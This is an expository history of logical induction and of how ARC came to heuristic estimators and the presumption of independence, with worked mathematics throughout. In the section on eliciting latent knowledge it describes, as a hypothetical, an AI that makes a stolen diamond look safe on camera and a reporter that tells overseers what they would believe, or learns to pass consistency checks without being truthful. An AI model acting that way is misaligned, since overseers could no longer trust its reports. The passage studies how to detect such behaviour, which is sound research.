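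Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices, which they leave open. But both searches are enormous. As written, the budget step goes through the possible combinations of true and false for all the sentences involved, and each extra sentence can double their number. If the price search tried ten prices for each of 100 sentences, it would have up to 10¹⁰⁰ lists to consider. The number of traders also grows every day. MIRI announced the algorithm in *New paper* (2016), describing it as computable but inefficient.

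### Where the prices end up

The theorems hold for every logical inductor, whether or not it uses this algorithm. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property being proved.

The most basic theorem is that the price of each sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader that never held more than one share could buy below 40 and sell above 60, making at least 20 cents each time.

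These limits are coherent. For example, suppose the axioms prove that φ and ψ can't both be true, but the price of "φ or ψ" stays below the sum of the prices of φ and ψ. A trader can buy "φ or ψ" and sell φ and ψ. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where both are true, what the trader owes always equals what it owns, so it keeps the price difference and can repeat the trade daily. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Demski's random theories could already approach coherent probabilities by computation. Logical induction improves on them mainly in its guarantees about prices before the limit.

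Non-dogmatism also holds in the limit. P∞(φ) is above 0 unless the axioms disprove φ, and below 1 unless they prove it. If the price of an undisproved φ fell toward 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell that low, 25 cents on the next, and so on. It would eventually own any number of shares for a total of $1, and there would always be a possible world in which all of them paid. There is also a numerical floor. If the axioms don't disprove φ, then

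P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ, and κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. Sentences with short descriptions therefore keep a larger minimum probability.

The non-dogmatism theorem has an odd consequence for Peano arithmetic. The axioms can't prove their own consistency, so the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never reaches probability 1, although nearly all mathematicians accept it. A logical inductor does become nearly certain of finite versions of the claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of the sentence "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n increases.

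### Learning before the proofs arrive

The theorem behind the prg example is called provability induction. If a program can write out φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time, and all of them are theorems, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

In other words, for any margin ε there is a day N after which the price of each φₙ on day n is above 1 − ε. The sentences must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be arbitrarily long. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. The theorem pairs the n-th sentence with the n-th day, but this matters little because it applies equally to the sequence of every second sentence, or of only the sentences at square positions.

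A similar theorem covers logical relationships. It may be impossible to predict whether prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but the sum of the three possibilities' prices on day n must approach $1 as n grows. If the sum kept falling to 90 cents, a trader could buy all three each time and wait for one to pay $1. More generally, the prices come to satisfy any linear inequality among truth values that a program can generate in polynomial time. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

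For claims with no usable pattern, the prices fall back on frequencies. To make this precise, let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms disprove it. A weighting gives each φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must have an infinite sum. A weighting that uses only 0s and 1s simply picks out some of the sentences. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + ... + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ) → p

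for every weighting that a polynomial-time program can produce, including those that depend continuously on the market's prices. The theorem is that Pₙ(φₙ) then also approaches p. This resembles the generalized Benford test, with traders in place of the programs that pick out sentences.

The paper's example uses very remote digits of π. Let A(n) be a function that grows so fast that nobody can compute the A(n)-th digit by day n, and let φₙ be "the A(n)-th digit of π is a 7". If 7s appear one time in ten under every weighting of the allowed kind, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy shares on those days and gain 2 cents per share on average, since about one in ten would pay $1. When the deductive process computes a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to $0 or $1. The theorem doesn't prove that the digits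 of π are pseudorandom in this sense, which remains an assumption.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as purely inductive. The price reaches 10 cents because traders that bet on another frequency lose money on earlier digits, so no argument about π is needed.

A stronger version of the theorem covers sentences that are true or false in blocks. Suppose the first sentence depends on whether one remote digit of π is even, the next 10 all depend on another digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. The share of true sentences may never converge, since each new block is much larger than everything before it. The price still approaches 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict. At times the market will have priced a billion sentences at 50 cents and nearly all of them will have been true. This looks like a serious error, but nearly all of those sentences depend on the same digit,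 so they count as only one observation.

### Expecting one's own later prices

So far the prices have been for yes-or-no claims. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as the share of inputs on which a certain program fails, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n from the prices of n sentences:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + ... + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

Suppose that on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are $1, $0.80, $0.40 and $0.20. The expected value of X is their average, 0.6. Using more closely spaced thresholds each day makes the approximation more precise.

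The market's prices are themselves outputs of a program, so the market can price sentences about its own later prices. Let f(n) be a later day than n, where f is a function that doesn't take too long to compute. For any sequence of quantities X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on that a program can describe in polynomial time,

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)") → 0.

By the theorem of expected future expectations, the market's current estimate of a quantity approaches its current estimate of what its later estimate will be. If the current estimate were 0.4 and the expected later estimate were 0.6, there would be reason to move to 0.6 now. Bayesian reasoners have the same property when they learn from observations, but here the later estimate can differ simply because there has been more time to compute. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes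 a related requirement, iterated estimation, for ARC's estimators.

Self-trust goes further by asking about cases in which the later price turns out high. Let I be 1 when the price of φₙ on day f(n) is clearly above p, 0 when it is at or below p, and something in between within a narrow margin just above p. Let T be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ(T × I) ≥ p × Eₙ(I), up to an error that approaches 0.

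If Eₙ(I) is not close to 0, we can divide by it and read the result as a conditional probability. Suppose a sentence costs 10 cents today. Conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, today's probability for the sentence should be at least about 95 percent.

The narrow margin matters because of sentences that refer to their own prices. Let φₙ be "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so trusting the later price would be a mistake. A sharp cutoff at 50 cents would make the self-trust inequality fail for this sentence. The gradual cutoff gives almost no weight to prices just above 50 cents, where the market prices of paradoxical sentences lie.

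A separate theorem covers such paradoxes. If χₙ is the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents. It gets so close that no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing which side of 80 cents it will fall on. Christiano, Yudkowsky and their co-authors found the same solution in 2013, but they had shown only that a suitable probability function exists, whereas a program can compute a logical inductor.

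### What the theorems leave out

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. In their example, every price is set to 0 on day 23, so the market gives probability 0 to 1 + 1 = 2 that day but still meets the criterion. Someone making a decision on day 23 therefore can't rely on a price just because it comes from a logical inductor.

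Waiting longer helps, but there is no general way to work out how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. We could then run two searches at once on any sentence, one for a proof and the other, using smaller and smaller margins, for a price at or below 1 − ε after the calculated day. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable. Otherwise, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together they would decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible for arithmetic, so no such program exists.

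Putting an interesting sentence into a sequence also doesn't help much, because provability induction and the frequency theorem allow finitely many exceptions, and that sentence could be one of them. This is a serious restriction for a question such as "does this particular network fail on more than one input in a million?" The theorems would apply to an infinite sequence of similar questions, with more computing time for each successive one, and would guarantee good answers only eventually.

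Users also can't make the algorithm focus on sentences relevant to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It considers more and more traders every day, regardless of which questions matter to them. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with efficiency and whether a logical inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false.

"Logical Induction" says that logical inductors are not for practical use. It compares them to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method either, but practical methods that combine the predictions of many models follow the same basic pattern. The paper expresses hope for a similar development in reasoning about mathematics. It suggests an experiment, untested in 2016, that would take a narrow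 subject and a set of fast traders and find roughly stable prices with standard approximation methods such as gradient descent.

Even if a logical inductor were fast, its prices might still be unexplained. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede that how a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". A price changes because the mixture of traders changes, and the criterion doesn't require that anyone be able to find a reason in that mixture. They leave open whether there is a more principled account of how a single new piece of reasoning should change a probability.

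### Where the ideas came from, and Christiano's part

Many of the ideas and methods came from outside MIRI. Garrabrant and colleagues took the notion of coherence from Gaifman and the practice of combining many simple experts from Solomonoff. They present the market as an extension of work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, who used a prediction market as a learning algorithm in 2012. The Dutch book tradition goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Garrabrant and colleagues also write that they use Demski's framework for assigning probabilities to sentences.

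An important change was to replace Solomonoff's experts, which each predict the data, with traders. A trader only has to find something wrong with the current prices, such as a difference between the prices of φ and "not not φ", so a very simple program can contribute a piece of logical knowledge. Showing the traders today's prices created the circularity that continuity and Brouwer's theorem resolved.

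Christiano is not one of the five authors. Garrabrant and colleagues thank him and 12 others, including Demski, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for comments and discussions. They cite two of his works, the 2014 report for its relaxed law about implication and the 2013 draft on self-reference as one of several ways to formalize knowledge of one's own beliefs.

Neither work contains the criterion, the traders or the algorithm. The 2013 result is closer to the paper than its brief citation suggests, because the two treat paradoxical sentences very similarly and both proofs depend on a fixed-point theorem. Christiano had discussed logical induction with the MIRI group by the time the paper appeared, six years before he and his colleagues at ARC proposed heuristic estimators.

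## 2016 to 2021: what was done with logical induction, and how the question reached neural networks

Logical inductors only supply probabilities, so after 2016 agent foundations researchers tried to use them to build a decision theory, a set of rules for choosing actions. Christiano went into machine learning instead, and by the end of 2021 he was asking what it means to explain a neural network's output.

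### Actions that the agent never takes

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) showed that the obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent can fail on a trivial problem. In this method, the inductor estimates how much the agent will get if it takes each available action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose that every day an agent can take either $5 or $10. It should learn to take the $10, but with some logical inductors it will take the $5 forever. Such an inductor correctly estimates that taking the $5 yields $5, but also estimates that taking the $10 yields nothing, and the agent never finds out that this is wrong. In the inductor's market, one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The bet is conditional on the agent taking the $10, so the market cancels it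 whenever the agent takes the $5. Because the agent takes the $5 every day, the trader never loses money and can keep placing the same bet.

The formula for a conditional estimate shows why the theorems don't prevent this. Let I be 1 if the agent takes the $10 and 0 otherwise. Then

E(money | agent takes $10) = E(money × I) / P(agent takes $10).

If the market gives the action a probability of 0.001 and the correct estimate is $10, the numerator should be 1 cent. Pricing the numerator at $0 is an error of only a cent, but it changes the estimate from $10 to $0. Logical induction guarantees that errors in the prices shrink toward 0, but if the probability of the action also shrinks toward 0, the ratio can still take almost any value.

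In a reply to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that proofs can correct the agent's estimate in this example. It is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so the estimate would be right if, every day, the inductor gave probability 1 to everything already proved and obeyed the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But the example stands in for harder problems, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience, and it gets no experience of actions it never takes.

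The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent acts at random on a small share of days. It then learns what the $10 is worth and nearly always takes it. However, one random action could be disastrous, and Garrabrant saw a larger problem in the difference between random and deliberate actions. Suppose, using illustrative amounts, that the agent also receives up to $100, in proportion to the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent and can't foresee when the agent will explore, so on exploration days the prediction is the same whichever action comes up, and the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent settles on the $10 and earns about $10 a day, but it would earn about $105 if it reliably took the $5.

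Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns information that an agent would do better to ignore. A poker player who bets only on good hands reveals them by betting, so the player does better to choose a policy before looking at the cards. A Bayesian agent can work out such a policy from its prior, but a logical inductor has no comparable prior to go back to. In 2017 Garrabrant knew of no way to combine choosing a policy in advance with logical uncertainty.

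### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids conditional estimates. Its agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In each round the agent picks an option, states the reward it expects on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives that option's reward. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

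A hypothesis, in this theory, is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The sum of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall without limit.

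An agent that meets both conditions can't stay stuck on the $5. After the rewards are rescaled, the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. An agent that keeps taking the $5 and expecting 0.5 has to test this hypothesis. Each test yields the promised 1, so the sum stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and after that its own estimate must be 1. Because it doesn't overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, so it has to take the $10 almost every time.

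The same argument works for bets on π. In round t, one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount x. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises x always delivers x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis does better than it promised, so the estimate must also approach at least 1/2. To earn the larger of the two amounts on average, the agent has to bet on the digit when x is below 1/2 and take x when it is above 1/2.

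Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Every hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over all rounds, so none is shut out permanently. But the allowances in round n total only about 1.6/n, which is too little to cause lasting overestimation. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

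Oesterheld and colleagues say that logical induction partly inspired their work, and their auction resembles its market, since programs with limited budgets compete and lose influence when they lose money. They did not carry over coherence, and they leave open whether a modified criterion could imply it. Their guarantees concern average rewards in the long run and don't rule out a single disastrous test, so Garrabrant's first worry about exploration still applies. Oesterheld and colleagues mention in passing that the hypotheses could be three-layer neural networks, but their theory is about what an agent should choose and doesn't explain what any network does.

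### How MIRI's agent foundations work ended

By the time that theory appeared, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main work. In 2017 MIRI had started a separate, mostly unpublished line of research, which became its largest focus. Part of it sought a basis for AI other than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed".

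That verdict did not cover agent foundations. The same update highlights Garrabrant's new work on modeling agents and several essays by Demski. Demski commented that one of the essays, "Radical Probabilism", could be seen as just an explanation of logical induction, but that it also pointed to an important shift in perspective.

In a December update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and began moving to public awareness and governance in 2023. The agent foundations team lasted until the end of June 2024, when Garrabrant and the others left to continue as independent researchers. Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results in time as AI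 advanced. MIRI did not point to any flaw in logical induction.

### Christiano's route to ARC

Christiano kept working with MIRI researchers for a while after the 2014 report on non-omniscience. He wrote a 2015 paper with two of them, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, which Soares (2016) cites in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* as part of a line of work that used "reflective oracles" to study game theory. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

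After finishing a PhD in learning theory in 2017, Christiano joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to the introduction to an interview by Filan (2021). In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from spring 2021, Christiano attributed leaving OpenAI largely to wanting to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, April 27, 2021) describes ARC as a nonprofit for research on intent alignment, which means making AI systems try to do what their operators want.

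Mark Xu, who joined ARC and co-wrote its 2022 paper on heuristic estimators, is another personal link. Evan Hubinger of MIRI mentored him in 2020, but MIRI lists the result as an essay on whether training produces deceptive models, a topic only distantly related to logical uncertainty.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) set out the problem that led ARC to look for a theory of explanation. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a predictor, a neural network that takes a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they would rate highly.

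Some plans look good only on camera. A plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or it might tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its computation. The problem is how to extract that information.

A natural first attempt is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?" People can supply the right answers for simple cases, but at least two reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks for the point where the diamond is. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching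 the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief openly takes it | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | a diamond | no | yes |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, and the reporters give the same answers in both. Training may therefore produce either reporter, and the difference would show up only when the answer matters most.

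Christiano and colleagues looked for another trace of the human simulator. In one of their examples, a plan has an innocuous-looking feature that helps it corrupt the camera. For plans with this feature, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 percent and a successful defense of the diamond 1 percent, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the feature considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely, so the human simulator splits the 50 percent evenly and reports 25 percent for each. It almost never reports both together, because either one would explain the picture. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6 percent of the time.

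The direct translator does not produce this strange correlation, so a training method could penalize reporters that do. But a bad reporter could learn which correlations the method checks for and adjust its answers to pass. More generally, a reporter can make its answers consistent without making them true.

### What would count as a reason

The two reporters would still be consistent for different reasons. The direct translator's answers fit together because they expose the structure of the predictor, which has to track where objects are to predict well, while the human simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. A training method that could identify why a reporter was consistent might be able to select the direct translator.

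At the end of 2021 this was probably the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues, but they admitted that it was vague and that they had no good answer to "what are reasons?" Their tentative answer was that a reason is a way of verifying that a model probably has some property. Suppose the property is that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes is likely to be there after 11 minutes. The crudest reason is "just because", which means running the whole model on many inputs and checking. A better one might be that two neurons, one for the diamond's presence at each time, are strongly connected. This explanation would also need facts about how the neurons typically behave, and somebody would have to verify those too.

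The same contrast between sampling and estimating from structure runs through ARC's later work. Christiano and colleagues also suggested that reasons might fundamentally concern conditional independence, meaning that two quantities are unrelated once some third fact is known. They were not sure that any of these definitions was right.

Christiano later described ARC's approach on the AI Alignment Forum as a search for the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output. In the vault example, the usual reason for a picture of a diamond is a diamond in front of the camera. A good enough account of that reason should no longer explain a new picture that had a different cause. Mechanistic anomaly detection is based on this idea. Xu told Filan in 2023 that ARC used "mechanism" to mean something close to a heuristic argument for why a system behaves as it does.

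### Whether anyone connected the two lines of work

In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues credit MIRI researchers with being interested in ontology identification long before them. Ontology identification is the problem of translating between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Christiano and colleagues do not mention logical induction in their discussion of related work, and they explicitly set aside decision theory and counterfactuals (what would have happened under a different choice), the subjects to which agent foundations researchers had applied it.

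Soares had argued more broadly in 2016 that a theory of probabilistic reasoning under deductive limits would make it easier to design AI systems whose reasoning people could understand in a principled way. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy doubted that people would ever understand practical AI systems that well, and Soares agreed that they probably wouldn't by default. Soares hoped to influence how people designed future systems, while ARC wanted to explain networks that had already been trained.

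The closest link comes from Andrew Critch, a co-author of "Logical Induction", and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They note that logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires. Filling those gaps would be progress toward a theory that could replace some machine learning experiments by predicting their results. This would apply logical induction to learning systems, but Critch and Krueger do not propose using it to explain a particular network's output.

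A brief search found no statement from before the 2022 paper in which Christiano, Garrabrant or Demski linked logical induction to explaining neural networks. This is only weak evidence against inheritance, since Christiano could have drawn on his years of work on unproved claims without saying so. The argument in the 2021 report is more informative, because it starts from a problem about training a reporter and concludes that a definition of "reason" is needed, without using any result about logical uncertainty.

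## 2022: heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

At the end of 2021 ARC needed a definition of a reason for a network's behavior. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which ARC published in November 2022, Christiano and colleagues looked for one in mathematics, where people often have good reasons to believe statements that they can't prove. Many of these reasons use the same rule. When people know of no connection between two quantities X and Y, they estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revise the estimate if a connection turns up. Christiano and colleagues call this existing rule the presumption of independence, and wanted to find out whether a program could apply it.

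### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to a large N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same holds for x + 2. It is extremely hard to calculate how often both are prime, so the presumption of independence supplies a guess:

P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln²N.

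There are N candidates for x, which gives an estimate of N/ln²N pairs, and this grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat the pairs as independent of each other, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many twin primes, as the twin prime conjecture asserts.

The estimate leaves out some obvious connections between x and x + 2. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, instead of 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corresponding factors for 5, 7 and 11 are 15/16, 35/36 and 99/100. All the known corrections together multiply the estimate by about 1.32. There are 3,424,506 twin prime pairs up to one billion, and adding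 up 1.32/ln²x over every x in that range comes within 0.1 percent of that count.

The same reasoning fails for pairs (x, x + 1). It again gives N/ln²N pairs of primes, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so (2, 3) is the only such pair.

An estimate of this kind can therefore be wrong for two reasons. One is chance, which the probabilities account for. For example, the uncorrected estimate for the number of twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one, but there are four. The other is a connection that everybody has overlooked. The probabilities leave this out, so a false conclusion about x and x + 1 could get probability 1. Christiano and colleagues call this second weakness defeasibility and don't try to quantify it.

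The twin prime conjecture is still unproven, though the heuristic argument for it takes only a paragraph. In August 2026 Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 240 apart. A few days later Weijie Su of OpenAI announced a bound of 186, found with the help of an AI model. The conjecture requires a bound of 2. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof remains far off because current methods face a structural obstacle that finer numerical optimization won't remove.

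Such arguments are common in number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard. Mathematicians still rely on such judgments because, as Gowers points out, they can't search efficiently for proofs without some sense of which statements are likely to be true.

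The presumption also applies outside number theory. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns its input into 256 scrambled bits. To estimate the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros, we can treat the inputs to each operation inside the function as independent. The output bits then behave like fair coin tosses, so a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Across all 2²⁵⁶ inputs, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

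Another example has 15 balls that start at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table. Describing all their positions and velocities takes 60 numbers. If we assume the balls are independent, we only need to follow the distribution for a single ball, which involves only four variables. After 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side, so there is about a 50 percent chance that most of them are on the left. This calculation would be no harder for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate. But it misses the rare case where every ball moves almost parallel to the center line and they start far enough apart that they never collide and never cross it. After a long time this case accounts for most of the remaining bias toward the left.

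### From proof checker to heuristic estimator

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement φ and a proposed proof π. It returns "true" if π proves φ, "false" if π disproves φ, and a question mark otherwise. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy. It is an efficient program that takes φ and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, ..., πₙ, and returns a probability for φ between 0 and 1. More generally, it takes a formal expression X that defines a number, and returns a best guess at that number, written

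Ẽ(X, π₁, ..., πₙ).

The estimator never returns a question mark. Before it receives any arguments, it already has a default estimate, Ẽ(X).

The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single one settles the matter. If Alice has a reason to think φ is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, the estimator must combine them. Christiano and colleagues work through an example that amounts to a map of towns joined by one-way roads, each with a numerical weight. The task is to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every town once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its roads. One argument improves on the default estimate by accounting for the roads that leave each town, and another by accounting for the roads that arrive. Suppose the default is 100 and the two arguments separately give 200 and 300. Christiano and colleagues treat the doubling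 and the tripling as independent corrections and multiply them, which gives 600 rather than the average of 250.

That rule can fail too, and sometimes does worse than the default when a few roads carry most of the weight. The derivation involves drawing roads at random in proportion to their weights. Drawing the same road twice violates both the condition on departures and the condition on arrivals, so the two conditions are not independent. A further correction for repeated draws typically gave better estimates than either argument alone.

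An estimator can easily satisfy the definition and still give poor estimates. In one of the paper's examples, an argument is a proof that X lies between two bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. A sensible guess is 1/2 for each and 1/4 for their product. But the tightest provable bounds on AB are 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), for (1 − A)B and for (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, although the products themselves always add up to 1.

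Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that accepts good informal arguments and isn't fooled by bad ones. Take an informal argument that X is about μ, of a kind that experts would be very surprised to see overturned. There should be a formal version π of that argument such that

Ẽ(X, S) ≈ μ for every set of arguments S that contains π,

however misleading the rest of S may be. A designer could meet this condition for any finite list of examples by writing the answers into the program, so they planned to keep a private collection of test cases.

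Jenner's outside summary, *ARC paper* (2022), places formal heuristic arguments between two existing ways of studying neural networks. Formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs, and interpretability research aims at descriptions that people can understand. A formal heuristic argument would be machine-checkable, like a proof, but would not have to give certainty or be understandable to people.

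### Six properties and one omission

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. In the table, S is any set of arguments; a, b and c are constants; and X and Y are quantities.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | Ẽ(c, S) = c |
| Linearity | Ẽ(aX + bY, S) = a × Ẽ(X, S) + b × Ẽ(Y, S) |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0 there is a heuristic argument π* such that Ẽ(X, S) ≥ 0 whenever S contains π* |
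| Irrelevant arguments | If π* is irrelevant to X, then adding π* to S leaves Ẽ(X, S) unchanged |
| Repetition and order | Ẽ(X, π₁, π₂) = Ẽ(X, π₂, π₁) = Ẽ(X, π₁, π₁, π₂), and so on |
| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(XY, S) = Ẽ(X, S) × Ẽ(Y, S) if S gives no reason to think that X and Y are related |

Ordinary averages obey the rules for constants and linearity, so the estimator has to treat a fixed number as if it were the average of something random. The midpoint estimator breaks linearity. Linearity and respect for proofs also guarantee that provably equal quantities get the same estimate once the estimator has the relevant arguments. If X = Y, then X − Y and Y − X are both provably at least 0, so the estimate of X − Y must be 0.

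The rules about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think that X and Y are related". Some cases are easy. If X is either 0 or 1, then X² provably equals X, so if the estimate for X is 1/2, the estimate for X² must also be 1/2, not 1/2 times 1/2. Cases are harder when S contains partial information, for example about how each pair of three quantities is related but not about all three together.

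Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, doesn't respect proofs, since it can give a negative estimate for a square.

One might also expect each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further away:

|Ẽ(X, S with π* added) − X| ≤ |Ẽ(X, S) − X|.

Christiano and colleagues left this requirement out because even an ideal reasoner would violate it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to favor either value, so the estimate for A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

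The proof still helps on average. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the average squared error falls from 3 to 2 once the value of A is known, and the error grows in only a quarter of the cases. But this benefit depends on how people choose the arguments, because someone who wants to mislead the estimator can present only the terms that move its estimate away from the true value.

### A circuit with three inputs

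Christiano and colleagues proposed estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1, as a simpler problem to work on than number theory. A Boolean circuit passes input bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The simplest estimator gives each input bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 and treats the two inputs to every gate as independent.

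Their worked example has three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The following circuit fits their numbers.

| Gate | Estimate if all gates are independent | True probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| F = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| G = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| H = D AND F | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| K = D AND G | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output = H XOR K | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The estimates are exact until the last gate. There the estimator treats H and K as independent and adds the chance that only H is 1 to the chance that only K is 1, which gives (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64. But H and K both depend on D, so they tend to be 1 together, and the XOR gate then outputs 0. Only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) make the circuit output 1, so the true probability is 2/8, or 16/64.

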